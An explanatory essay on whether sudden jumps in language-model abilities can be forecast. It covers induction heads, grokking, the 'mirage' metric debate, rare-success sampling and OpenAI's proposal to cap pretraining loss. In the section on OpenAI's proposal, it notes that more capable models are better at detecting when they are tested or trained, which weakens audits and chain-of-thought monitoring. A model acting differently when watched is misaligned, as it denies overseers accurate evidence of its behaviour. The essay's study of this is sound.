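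Ganguli and colleagues also point out that developers may not know about an ability until somebody tests for it. They asked language models to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend, a use they oppose. Their largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring system. Accuracy rose with model size, so this is more an example of an overlooked ability than a sudden one. A forecast of whether a model will cross a capability ceiling can still miss such an ability, because forecasts cover only the abilities that somebody thought to list.

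### Why an ability might appear suddenly

An ability may appear suddenly because it requires several skills at once. Finding a flaw in a program, for example, might require a model to read the code, follow a value through a loop, and recognise an unsafe operation. A model with only two of these skills would still fail, so its score would rise only once it learned the third. Wei and colleagues suggest that a reasoning task with many sequential steps may similarly need a model with at least a proportional number of layers. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) cites work on language-model checkpoints in which models learned component tasks before the tasks that combine them.

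This explanation is plausible, but BIG-Bench results from models of up to 540 billion parameters support it only weakly, because logical and causal reasoning tasks were not especially likely to be emergent. It is also the most hopeful explanation for forecasters, who could test the components separately if anyone knew what they were.

An ability may also appear suddenly because a circuit, a group of components that work together, forms in a short stretch of training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-documented case, the formation of induction heads. An induction head is a type of attention head, a part of the network that draws on earlier tokens. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes whatever followed it more likely to come next. If a story has mentioned "Anneke Vos", the head raises the probability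 of "Vos" the next time "Anneke" appears, even if the name never occurred in the training data. An induction head relies on another head in an earlier layer, so a one-layer model cannot form one.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 models through training, from toy networks of a few layers to large language models. They measured how much better each model predicted the 500th token of a passage than the 50th, which shows how well it uses earlier text. Every model with more than one layer gained most of this ability during a brief period early in training, just as its induction heads formed. The training loss showed only a bump. When the researchers changed the architecture so that the heads formed at a different time, the timing of the ability changed to match. Removing the heads from small models greatly reduced the ability, but the evidence for large models is only correlational.

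*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) reports the same timing on an artificial task, where the loss suddenly dropped to almost zero as the circuit formed. In comments on OpenAI's safety framework, SaferAI said the whole change happened within a fivefold increase in compute, and warned that tests at every fourfold increase might be too far apart to catch a similar change.

Induction heads show that a model can change abruptly with little sign of it in the loss. But even a two-layer model forms them, so they are not evidence that large models acquire circuits that small ones lack. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) describes a study by Yang and colleagues that comes closer to showing this. The study found a three-stage circuit for abstract rules in models with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. Four GPT-2 models, with 124 million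 to 1.5 billion parameters, lacked a robust version of the first stage and did badly on the rules. But GPT-2 is also much older and had different training data, so size may not be the reason.

In grokking, a network memorises its training examples, keeps failing on new ones for a long time, and then abruptly learns the general rule. Researchers first saw this in small networks trained on algorithmic tasks, such as addition that wraps around like the hours on a clock. The network gets every training sum right early on, so from then on the training loss gives almost no sign that the network will later learn the rule.

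Berti and colleagues describe two attempts to connect grokking to language models. Huang and colleagues found that a model given a lot to memorise must be much larger or train for much longer to learn the general rule. Abramov and colleagues produced grokking on questions that require combining several real-world facts, after adding extra facts to the training set. Grokking may be rarer in pretraining, though, because grokking experiments typically repeat a small dataset many times and pretraining usually repeats its text far less.

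*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) tries to explain how loss can fall smoothly while abilities appear suddenly. It supposes that a model learns skills in discrete units, called quanta, starting with the ones it uses most often, and that frequency of use falls off as a power law.

As a simple case, suppose the k-th most common skill comes up in proportion to 1/k², and each skill removes the same amount of error whenever it comes up. A model that has learned the first n skills still makes errors on the rest, and the sum of 1/k² over the rest is about 1/n. Going from 1,000 skills to 2,000 therefore halves the removable loss, and the loss across many such models follows a smooth power law. Yet each skill is learned in a single step, and learning the 1,500th removes less than a tenth of one percent of the remaining removable loss.

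Michaud and colleagues confirmed the prediction on toy datasets. In language models, they sorted predictions into skills automatically and found tentative evidence that the frequencies roughly followed the expected power law. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that their theory can predict how loss falls with model size but usually underestimates how fast it falls with further training. As one alternative, it proposes a "domino" model, in which learning one skill sets off the next, but it doesn't claim that this model fully describes scaling either. To forecast when a model will learn a skill, one would need to know how often it is needed to predict the training data under Michaud and colleagues' theory, or which skills come before it under the domino model.

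### Scores that fall before they rise

On some tasks, larger models do worse. Five of the 210 BIG-Bench tasks followed this pattern, and four of those tested social bias. Such a decline can reverse, as it did with GPT-4 on the betting task Hindsight Neglect. Researchers call a decline followed by improvement U-shaped scaling.

Some training and prompting methods can also start to help only once models are large enough. Wei and colleagues cite an experiment in which fine-tuning on instructions made models of 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks, but helped a model trained with about 10^23 FLOP. Chain-of-thought prompting does worse than direct answers in small models and much better in large ones. A developer who tried either method only on small models would have had good reason to drop it and no reason to include it in a forecast.

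Wu and Lo (2024), as summarised by Berti and colleagues, think U-shaped curves may explain some flat performance curves. They divided MMLU questions into ten groups by difficulty. As models grew, scores on the hard questions fell and then rose, while scores on the easy ones rose, dipped and rose again. The two trends cancelled out at first, so the overall score stayed flat until both turned upwards. Wu and Lo fitted the easy and hard questions separately and predicted the jump better than the usual S-curve did. Berti and colleagues caution that the method relies on hindsight to sort questions and place the threshold, and may not extend beyond multiple-choice tests.

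A falling score is worse for a forecaster than a flat one, because it supports a confident forecast in the wrong direction. Suppose three models, each trained with ten times the compute of the last, score 45, 40 and 35. A straight line through these scores predicts 30 for the next model, well below a ceiling of 60. But if the curve is U-shaped, the next model might score 80. More careful fitting would not help, because the three scores show no sign of the turn.

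### What a score at chance level tells a forecaster

Suppose four small models score 25%, 26%, 24% and 25% on a four-option test of some dangerous skill. A curve that starts to rise at twice the largest model's compute fits these scores as well as one that starts to rise at a thousand times that compute, or one that never rises. The forecaster knows that the small models lack the skill but can't tell from these scores when larger models will gain it. Wei contrasts GPT-4's loss, which OpenAI predicted from far smaller models, with behaviours that are "not predictable even with 2x less compute".

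The BIG-Bench results allow a crude estimate of how long such a flat stretch lasts. Before PaLM, every model had scored near chance on 87 of the tasks that Wei and colleagues could classify. PaLM beat chance on 42 of them, nearly half, and its largest version used roughly five to eight times as much compute as the largest earlier models. Seventeen of the 42 abilities first appeared in smaller PaLM models that used less compute than GPT-3. These results cover only one generation of models from 2022, and beating chance is far from reaching most ceilings, but they give little reason to treat a score at chance as reassuring.

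A safety margin measured in points offers little protection when an ability can arrive without warning. A model that scores 25% is 45 points below a ceiling of 70% and looks safer than one that scores 60%, but the forecaster may know less about what the weaker model's successor will do. This is partly why OpenAI's proposal to limit the loss instead is appealing.

### What the sceptics concede

Wei and colleagues' definition rules out forecasting an emergent ability by extending the scores of smaller models. They do not claim that every other method must fail, and they hope a better understanding of emergence will make prediction possible. On six emergent BIG-Bench tasks, they found that LaMDA's loss on the answers improved even while its scores stayed near chance, so the small models were getting better in a way the scores did not reflect. But Wei and colleagues could not use the loss to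 predict when the scores would rise.

Other researchers argued that the jumps come from the metric. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine (2024) that even if this is right, the abilities remain unpredictable in one sense, because the argument provides no way to predict which metrics will jump, or when.

A sudden change can also be predictable. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, studied a simplified transformer on a minimal task and found that the time before an induction head appears grows with the square of the input's length. Berti and colleagues describe a similar result by Gu and colleagues, who mixed a small set of invented biographies into a large body of web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the mixture, the model learned almost nothing from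 them, even after seeing each detail thousands of times. Gu and colleagues derived a formula in which that threshold falls as a power of the model's size.

The philosopher Havlík (2025) makes the same distinction in general terms in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, which defends emergence as a real phenomenon. He thinks it is practically impossible to say when a network will acquire a given ability, and cites a finding that changing one initial parameter by about 10^-10 can matter as much as replacing all the initial values with new random ones. But he compares networks to the weather, which is extremely sensitive to small changes but still predictable in principle.

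In 2023 Wei called it an open question whether a two-step forecast, which predicts a model's loss on a task and then its performance from that loss, could predict sudden jumps in ability. A year later, Meta's two-step forecast for ARC Challenge came close to the actual result, but it used data from Llama 2 models that could already do the task.

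## The case that sudden jumps come from the metric

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that many of the jumps Wei and colleagues had catalogued come from how researchers score a model's answers, and that the models themselves improve steadily. The paper won an Outstanding Paper award at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. If the argument is right, forecasters should be able to predict many of the jumps by scoring small models with a better metric.

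### How a steady gain becomes a jump

Suppose the correct answer to a question is ten tokens long, and the question is scored by exact match, which gives credit only when all ten tokens are right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting all ten right |
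|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 95% | 0.5 | 60% |
| 99% | 0.1 | 90% |

Between the first row and the fifth, the model makes one fewer mistake at each step, but its exact-match score barely rises at first and then climbs to 35%. A tester with 100 questions would probably see no correct answers from the first model and one or none from the second, and might conclude that the ability suddenly appeared a little later.

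Schaeffer and colleagues connect this to the scaling laws. They suppose that the loss per token falls as a power of the number of parameters, though any smooth decline would do. The chance of getting a token right is e^(−loss), so for an answer of L tokens

accuracy = e^(−L × loss)

Suppose a model's loss per answer token starts at 0.8 and halves with every tenfold increase in model size. Exact-match accuracy on ten-token answers then rises from 0.03% to 1.8%, 14%, 37% and 61%. The negative logarithm of the accuracy halves each time, just as the loss does. OpenAI relied on the same pattern when it forecast GPT-4's coding scores.

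When answers are longer, the visible rise appears at a larger model size. *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence* (2026) gives the increase in size as a factor of k^(1/a) for an answer with k parts, where a is the exponent of the scaling law. In the example above, a is about 0.3, so a model needs roughly 2,100 times as many parameters to do as well on ten-token answers as on one-token answers.

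Multiple-choice tests can produce jumps without any long answers, because the grade depends only on which option the model gives the highest probability. Suppose four successive models give the right one of two options probabilities of 30%, 45%, 55% and 70%. Their grades are 0, 0, 1 and 1. The Brier score, here the squared gap between the probability and 1, improves gradually from 0.49 to 0.30, 0.20 and 0.09. A real test averages over many questions, so its overall score will jump only if the probability of the right option passes 50% on many of them at about the same model size.

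### Testing the explanation

Schaeffer and colleagues began with OpenAI's GPT-3 family, which outsiders could query. They collected answers to two-digit multiplications and four-digit additions from four models with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. Under exact match, accuracy showed the familiar jump with model size when the correct result had four or five digits. They then scored the same answers by token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the correct result. The jump disappeared, and the models improved steadily with size. As the formula predicts, accuracy fell roughly geometrically as the correct result got longer, and the number of errors grew roughly in proportion to its length.

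This is good evidence that the metric shaped the jump in arithmetic. But the curve includes only four models, with a 26-fold gap in size between the largest two, and almost any four rising points will look smooth.

They next surveyed BIG-Bench, where Wei and colleagues had counted 67 emergent tasks. For each combination of task, metric and model family, they compared the total change in score with the typical change from one model size to the next. A high ratio suggests a jump. At most 5 of the 39 metrics they examined produced a high ratio. In Wei's hand-made list, jumps appeared under only 4 metrics, and 2 of those, multiple-choice grade and exact match, accounted for more than 92% of them. BIG-Bench often scores a task in several ways, so a real jump in ability should have appeared under the other metrics too. The 92% figure is weaker evidence without a count of how often testers used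 those two metrics, since most jumps will appear under whichever metrics are most common.

Google's LaMDA offered a more direct check because BIG-Bench includes its outputs. Schaeffer and colleagues took tasks on which LaMDA jumped under multiple-choice grade and rescored them with the Brier score, and the jumps disappeared. They also suspect that luck produced some of the claimed jumps. With at least 220 tasks, about 40 metrics per task and about ten model families, a few combinations will jump by chance. (They put the number of combinations at around a million, though their own figures multiply to about 90,000.)

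Finally, they tried to create jumps in image models, where they knew of no reported jumps. They trained small networks to compress photographs and rebuild them, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted the share of photographs rebuilt to within a fixed error, the score jumped at a certain size. They also found a jump in networks that classify handwritten characters when a network got credit only for classifying several characters in a row correctly. A harsh metric is therefore enough to produce a jump, but only the arithmetic and BIG-Bench results are evidence about whether harsh metrics produced the jumps reported in language models.

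Schaeffer and colleagues claim less than their paper's title suggests. They say that some reported abilities appear to be mirages, and state explicitly that they are not claiming language models cannot have emergent abilities. They could not query PaLM, Gopher or Chinchilla, which supplied much of the original evidence. Schaeffer went further in Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), where he said of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming". Arithmetic and BIG-Bench tasks seem like limited evidence for that conclusion.

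### What a score of zero can hide

The other half of the argument is that testers use too few questions. On a 50-question test, the lowest score above zero is 2%, so a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will almost certainly score zero, the same as one that never succeeds.

A model that scores zero on a small test may still have a true success rate of several percent. If that rate is q, the model fails all of n independent questions with probability (1 − q)^n. This probability falls to 5% when q is about 3/n, because ln 20 is about 3. A score of 0 out of 50 is therefore compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%. If the answers are ten tokens long, a model with that success rate gets about 75% of its tokens right. By the table above, a successor that got 95% of tokens right would score 60%.

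A tester who wants to rule out a success rate above 0.1% needs about 3,000 failures in a row. For lower rates, ordinary testing soon becomes impractical. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) notes that when the true rate is far below 1/n, where n is the number of samples, the measured rate is almost always zero, so it cannot distinguish a probability of 10^-10 from one of 10^-20.

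Schaeffer and colleagues also checked this on GPT-3. When they tested the models on many more arithmetic questions, every model in the family scored above chance even under exact match, and accuracy rose smoothly with size.

### Sampling until the model succeeds

Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation*, turned the point about test size into a forecasting method. They disagree with Schaeffer and colleagues about changing the metric, because a smoother score does not explain the sudden rise in the score that people care about. They keep the strict pass-or-fail test and have the model attempt each question until it has succeeded once or twice. They then estimate the success rate by dividing the number of successes by the number of attempts, so a model that first succeeds on its 5,000th attempt has an estimated rate of 0.02%. They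 cap attempts at 10,000 on programming problems and 100,000 on other tasks.

Hu and colleagues trained one series of models on code and another on a mixture of code and text. They used six models in each series, with roughly 30 million to 1.5 billion parameters, to forecast how often a model with 2.4 billion parameters would succeed. They first fitted a single curve to the average success rate on each test. They then tried a separate curve for each question, because a small model may solve an easy question nearly every time and a hard one almost never. When a question had too few successes to fit a curve, they used the loss on the correct answer as a guide.

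| Test | Actual success rate | Forecast from a single curve | Forecast question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (code models) | 5.99% | 6.55% | 5.99% |
| HumanEval (mixed models) | 4.28% | 5.19% | 4.40% |
| Date Understanding (mixed models) | 0.35% | 0.38% | 0.35% |
| Emoji Movie (mixed models) | 0.26% | 0.24% | 0.31% |

The best of these forecasts missed the actual rate by 0.05% of its value, the figure given in the paper's abstract. The same method missed by 19% on Emoji Movie, in which the model must name a film from a plot told in emoji. It is the only task in the table that researchers usually cite as an emergent ability. The single-curve forecasts were off by 9% to 21%.

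Errors of that size would be tolerable for most capability ceilings. The forecasts' short range is a bigger limitation. The 2.4-billion-parameter model took only about 2.5 times the compute of the largest model used to predict it, whereas OpenAI's HumanEval forecast for GPT-4 covered a thousandfold increase in compute. That 2.4-billion-parameter model also still failed at least 94% of the time on every test, so Hu and colleagues had not yet forecast a score through the range where it rises steeply.

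The method also has practical limits. It works only where random guessing scores zero, which excludes multiple-choice tests. At very low success rates, lucky guesses can outnumber successes that come from real ability. Hu and colleagues removed 9 of 50 Emoji Movie questions for this reason, because the film's title was a common word that even a weak model might produce. Cost is also a problem when testing for dangerous abilities. A hundred thousand attempts at naming a film are cheap, but as many attempts at breaking into a simulated company network would be very expensive.

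### Why the sharp metric still matters

A ceiling on dangerous abilities applies to completed tasks. A model that gets nine of the ten steps of an attack right has not broken in, and a regulator who wants to prevent break-ins has little reason to give it partial credit. Wei uses arithmetic to make the same objection to partial credit. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 wants 38, and although 37 is closer than −2.591, giving it partial credit would be arbitrary and reveal little about whether the model can add.

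*Emergent abilities and grokking* (2023) compares the problem to training for a one-metre hurdle. The athlete's jump improves gradually, but the chance of clearing the hurdle, which corresponds to crossing the capability ceiling, rises sharply once the jump is nearly high enough.

The metric argument implies that scores on long tasks should rise most steeply. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) calculates how long a task a model can complete if every step has the same probability of success and the model never corrects a mistake. At 99% per step, the model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps, and at 99.9%, one of 693 steps. A gain of 0.9 percentage points, which might look like stagnation on a test of single steps, therefore lets the model do tasks ten times as long.

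Schaeffer and colleagues can accept nearly all of this and still argue that forecasters should use the smooth measure to predict the sharp one. If the chance of getting each token right rises from 90% to 95%, the exact-match score on ten-token answers rises from about 35% to 60%, so a forecaster who can predict the first rise can predict the second. Schaeffer and colleagues recommend forecasting with continuous metrics, or using a lot of test data if the metric is sharp. In 2023 Wei still considered it an open question whether a smooth measure could predict the sharp one, but he agrees that such a measure would be very significant.

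Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues later tested the idea in *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025), using models of 14 million to 12 billion parameters and GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems. They fitted a power law to the negative logarithm of the success rate and used models trained with less compute to predict the one trained with the most. The forecasts were reliable only when at least one of those models had used about a hundredth of the target's compute or more. The fitted curve for a single attempt also levelled off at a success rate of roughly 14% as compute increased. Later models, with better data and post-training, have far exceeded that.

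They also predicted success from the probability a model gives to a written-out correct solution, a smooth measure of the kind Wei had asked about. The constants in this formula barely changed even when they fitted it only to models with a hundred-thousandth of the target's compute. But its predictions were no more accurate overall, and a developer would still have to forecast that probability for a model that does not exist yet.

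### What has to be true for the reply to work

The reply works only if the smooth quantity follows a predictable curve beyond the range of the small models. Hu and colleagues studied emergence on eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to follow odd patterns, such as rewriting dates in a made-up format. On five of them, success rates rose smoothly from tiny values but faster and faster, so the usual curve would have underestimated the larger models. Hu and colleagues proved that multiplying the success rates of several steps cannot cause this acceleration if each step follows the usual curve, so the p^10 argument does not explain it. Later work, reviewed in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), has also found sharp changes in some continuous metrics.

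The forecast of the smooth quantity also has to be very precise, because the sharp metric magnifies any error. If an attack has 100 steps and the forecast is that the model will complete each one 99% of the time, the predicted success rate for the whole attack is 37%. If the per-step forecast is half a percentage point too high, the true success rate is 22%, and if it is half a point too low, the true rate is 61%. With a ceiling at 50%, an error too small to matter on most benchmarks would determine whether the training run should go ahead.

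Schaeffer and colleagues use p^L to convert per-token accuracy, p, into an exact-match score for answers of L tokens. They acknowledge that this is only an approximation, because errors on different tokens are not independent. It can fail badly when questions differ in difficulty. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and a model gets 99% of tokens right on half the questions and 51% on the rest. Its average is 75%, for which the formula gives an exact-match score of 6%, but the true score is about 45%, because the model solves nearly all the easier questions. A forecaster who used the average would wrongly predict that the model stays below a 40% ceiling. Fitting each question separately avoids this mistake.

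For agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks by themselves, the formula can err in either direction. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) analyses 23,392 agent runs, in which one model completed 76% of short tasks. For tasks about four times as long, the formula predicted 33%, but the model completed only 22%. In *Benchmarking the Residual*, Peng, Lyu and colleagues (2026) cite an experiment in which agents fixed 59% of software bugs when they started from correct code but only 37% when they had to build on their own earlier changes, because early mistakes made the later work harder. Peng and colleagues also point out that an agent can do better than the formula predicts if it notices and repairs its mistakes. The forecast would then be too low, which is the more worrying error when predicting whether a model will cross a ceiling.

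The forecaster first has to know which smooth quantity to measure. An addition problem has one right answer, so a tester can check it token by token. A working program can take many forms, so, as Hu and colleagues note, the probability a model gives to one reference solution is not its chance of finding any working solution. Nobody may know the steps of a new kind of cyberattack until someone has carried it out. *Emergent abilities and grokking* therefore doubts that even a perfect forecast of a model's loss would reveal which tasks it can solve that a model with a tenth of the compute can't.

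## The case for limiting pretraining loss instead

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, largely agrees with the sceptics that nobody can say in advance which abilities a model will have at a given loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, he proposes that developers instead agree not to train a model below a certain pretraining loss until people have better ways of monitoring AI systems. Forecasters would then only have to predict the loss.

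### What OpenAI proposes

Pachocki wants an industry standard that sets a first limit on development and specifies what developers must achieve before exceeding it. Further limits would follow. The first limit would use perplexity and other measurements, which he does not name. His example of an achievement that would lift it is a successor to chain-of-thought monitors, which check a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour.

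Pachocki ties the limit to monitoring because he expects monitoring to get harder as the loss falls. More capable models are better at detecting when they are being tested or trained, so the usual audits reveal less. He thinks AI will also speed up monitoring research, but probably not enough to keep up with pretraining at full speed.

On 30 November, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, took up the idea. They called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said that, alongside other evaluations, it offers the most promising basis for shared thresholds. They also want the condition for passing the first threshold to focus on how well people can monitor the models. PYMNTS noted that Pachocki set neither a first limit nor a date. Altman and Brockman haven't proposed a number either, so nobody can yet say whether a planned run would break the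 rule.

### Why the forecast gets easier

A loss limit needs only the first of the three predictions that an ordinary capability ceiling requires. That is the prediction of loss from the training plan, and it has the best record. OpenAI's forecast for GPT-4 is the best-known success. More recently, *Marin preregistered the loss for a 1e23 FLOPs MoE run* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Marin team, which develops language models in the open, registered a predicted loss of 2.252 before starting a run of 10^23 FLOP. The finished model's loss was lower than predicted. Under a loss limit, this is the dangerous direction of error, because a model that was forecast to stay above the limit can end up below it.

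A loss limit also avoids some of the problems with test scores. Even a tiny model has a measurable loss on any text, so forecasters don't have to work from small models that all score at chance. Loss also doesn't magnify small errors the way a pass-or-fail metric does. The limit would even cover dangerous abilities nobody has thought to test for, as long as they come with lower loss.

Unlike a limit on raw FLOP, a loss limit does not loosen as training methods improve, because it applies to the result of training rather than the compute used. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by thezvi, considers perplexity a much better metric than compute for this reason, though he is unsure that it is exactly the right one.

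The forecast would still have to be very accurate. Pachocki expects important new abilities at losses between 0.68 and 0.70 on OpenAI's code, a range 0.02 wide. A 3% error in a forecast of 0.70 is 0.021, slightly more than that whole range. OpenAI plots its new loss figures by date, so they don't settle how predictable its losses are. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) asks for the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Outsiders could then check whether the losses follow a curve that somebody could have extended in advance.

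Future losses may also be harder to predict than past ones, because the small models used for the prediction have to be trained with the same methods as the large one, and those methods may soon change quickly. Pachocki says AI has already made meaningful contributions to the design of OpenAI's latest models, and he thinks it could produce an avalanche of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027.

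### The losses OpenAI has published

OpenAI measured every model's loss on the same snapshot of its code, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* explains. Microsoft later tested one of its own models on the same code.

| Loss (log-perplexity) | Perplexity | Model | What its developer says about that level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.69 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
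| 0.91 | 2.48 | GPT-4 | Useful reasoning in written steps |
| 0.819 | 2.27 | Microsoft's MAI-2 Base | Similar to the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
| 0.76 | 2.14 | An unnamed OpenAI model | Solutions to open problems in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 1.97 to 2.01 | Future models | Major new abilities that Pachocki cannot name |

The average uncertainty about the next token fell only from 2.7 equally likely choices for the first ChatGPT to 2.1 for a model that does original mathematics. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year, but Pachocki says the groundbreaking results began when it switched to the model with a loss of about 0.76. He also associates losses below 0.8 with transformative abilities in cybersecurity.

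The loss has recently started to fall much faster. In a METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for 13 models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take nearly three years at the older rate and less than five months at the newer one.

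Pachocki attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term investments in research and computing, and only in small part to automation. In *gw's Shortform*, the LessWrong user gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, while improvements from ordinary human research accumulated. On this account, OpenAI then solved its problems and applied all the improvements at once, with a lot of unused computing power available. gw doesn't claim to know this, but thinks it should be the default explanation until someone offers a better one. Methodical readers of the chart may find it a sensible starting point, and if it is right, the fast rate may not last.

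Neither rate is a good basis for forecasting a particular run, since a trend over time mixes changes in compute, data and technique.

The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of how OpenAI measured it. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, and notes that OpenAI admits the set of held-out data is small. thezvi also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for the new tokenizer OpenAI introduced with GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer split the same code into 3% fewer tokens, a model exactly as good as GPT-4 would have a loss of 0.94 instead of 0.91. Such a tokenizer change would hide more than a year of progress at the older rate and make the early part of the curve look too flat. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

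### The weaknesses Pachocki admits

Pachocki lists four weaknesses of perplexity as a shared metric. Developers test on different text and train on different data, which makes their losses hard to compare. Perplexity does not correspond to any task people care about. It also does not measure progress made outside pretraining, including chain-of-thought reasoning. A limit on loss alone would therefore let a developer do any amount of post-training on a model whose loss stayed just above the limit.

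The last weakness is that nobody knows the lowest loss a model can reach on OpenAI's code. Pachocki expects that as models approach this minimum, smaller reductions in loss will bring larger leaps in intelligence.

What a limit permits depends heavily on the floor. If the floor is 0.50, a model with a loss of 0.76 has 0.26 of removable loss, and lowering its loss to 0.70 removes 23% of that. If the floor is 0.65, the model has only 0.11 of removable loss, and the same reduction removes 55%. In the Chinchilla example, a hundred times the compute roughly halved the removable loss. At that rate, going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take about 6 times the compute with the lower floor and about 190 times with the higher one. A series of limits spaced 0.06 apart could therefore allow a modest upgrade at first and an enormous one later.

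### Where to put the limit

Pachocki and Yudkowsky agree that nobody predicted which abilities would appear at which loss, and this is a serious problem for anyone choosing a limit. In 2023, when GPT-4 had a loss of 0.91, a regulator who wanted to stop short of transformative hacking abilities could not have known whether to choose 0.85, 0.80 or 0.70. Developers are in the same position today. A loss limit makes the forecaster's job easier, but whoever sets the limit must still answer the hardest question, which is what abilities a model will have at a given loss.

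They could avoid the question by setting the limit just below the loss of the best existing model. They would not need to predict what a model with lower loss could do, only to judge that training one without knowing is too risky. The limit would probably also block some harmless models.

thezvi accepts Pachocki's account of the mathematical results but questions whether the lower loss caused them. Nearly everything about AI models improves over time, so any measure that improves steadily will line up with new abilities. To separate the effects, OpenAI could give base models with different losses the same post-training and compare the results. Raschka, who stresses that perplexity measures prediction and not success at tasks, still finds it fascinating how well it tracks the performance people perceive in practice.

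Researchers at Google DeepMind object that a low perplexity does not prove accuracy, PYMNTS reports. This is because loss depends on how much probability a model gives the right token, not on whether that token is its first choice. Suppose that four times in a row, one model gives the right token a probability of 45% and a wrong token 50%. Its first choice is always wrong, and its loss is 0.80. A second model gives the right token 90% three times and 1% once. Its first choice is right three times out of four, but its loss is 1.23, because confident mistakes add a lot to the loss.

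This is an extreme case. Over a large body of text, accuracy and loss usually improve together, so the objection does little to weaken the claim that a large fall in loss means a better model. It matters more for a rule whose outcome might depend on a loss difference of 0.01.

### Does equal loss mean equal ability?

A common limit is fair and safe only if two models with the same loss have roughly the same abilities. Du and colleagues found that this held for models of different sizes when they kept the data, tokenizer and architecture the same.

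In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023) found exceptions. They trained models on simplified datasets until the loss was as low as it could go, and found three ways to change how well the models did on other tasks without changing the loss: training past that point, making the model larger, and changing the training algorithm. The better models differed from the others in their flatness, meaning that small changes to their parameters hardly affected the loss.

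If frontier models behaved like this, a developer could keep improving a model while its loss stayed the same. But Liu and colleagues compared models that had reached the lowest possible loss on artificial data. Frontier models learn from far more varied text, and their losses are still falling.

In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) examined the question with more realistic models. They studied how a model's loss on one body of text relates to its loss on other text and on downstream tasks. The pretraining data strongly affected that relationship, while model size, training settings and even large changes in architecture had little effect.

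These results are encouraging for a developer that wants to limit its own models and keeps its data much the same, but discouraging for a limit that applies to several developers, because competitors train on different data. Suppose one company trains mostly on code and another mostly on scientific papers. When both companies' models reach a loss of 0.76 on OpenAI's code, the second company's model may know far more biology. A limit on code loss would stop the first company sooner, even if the second had the more dangerous model.

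Pachocki gives an example of this from OpenAI's history. He says how well GPT-2 and GPT-3 predict code is a poor guide to their general abilities, given what OpenAI trained them on. He suggests that losses on general text would still allow a useful comparison between those models and modern ones. He reported losses on code because OpenAI relies on them most today.

### Comparing losses between developers

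Developers who use different tokenizers get different losses on the same test text. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's tokenizer uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI's. Each token is then easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would seem closer to any fixed limit. Several OpenAI employees replied that the company had not made a specific proposal and that adjusting for tokenizers is not hard.

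The usual adjustment is to measure bits per byte. A byte is a unit of stored text, roughly one character of English or code, and its number does not depend on the tokenizer. The formula is

bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (0.693 × number of bytes)

where 0.693 is the natural logarithm of 2, which converts the loss into bits.

For example, suppose a file of code contains a million bytes. One developer's tokenizer divides it into 250,000 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.80 nats per token, for a total of 200,000 nats. A second developer's tokenizer divides the same file into 320,000 tokens, and its model has a loss of 0.625 nats per token, for the same total. Both models predict the file equally well, at 0.29 bits per byte. But a rule that prohibited losses below 0.70 nats per token would allow the first model and ban the second.

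O’Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, rejects loss limits partly because models differ in tokenizer and vocabulary. Measuring loss in bits per byte mostly solves that problem, but it does not address his other objection, that perplexity cannot show what an agent will do once it has access to real systems. He would instead test models on tasks and safety behaviour in isolated environments, but the results of those tests would again be hard to predict before training.

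A common test would also have to give each model the same amount of earlier text, since models predict better with more context. And it would have to use text that no developer has trained on.

Microsoft's 0.819 shows that a direct comparison is possible under favourable conditions. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, said that OpenAI had let Microsoft use its test set and that the two companies use the same tokenizer. He called this access a special case and suggested using bits per byte and different test sets for comparisons with other developers.

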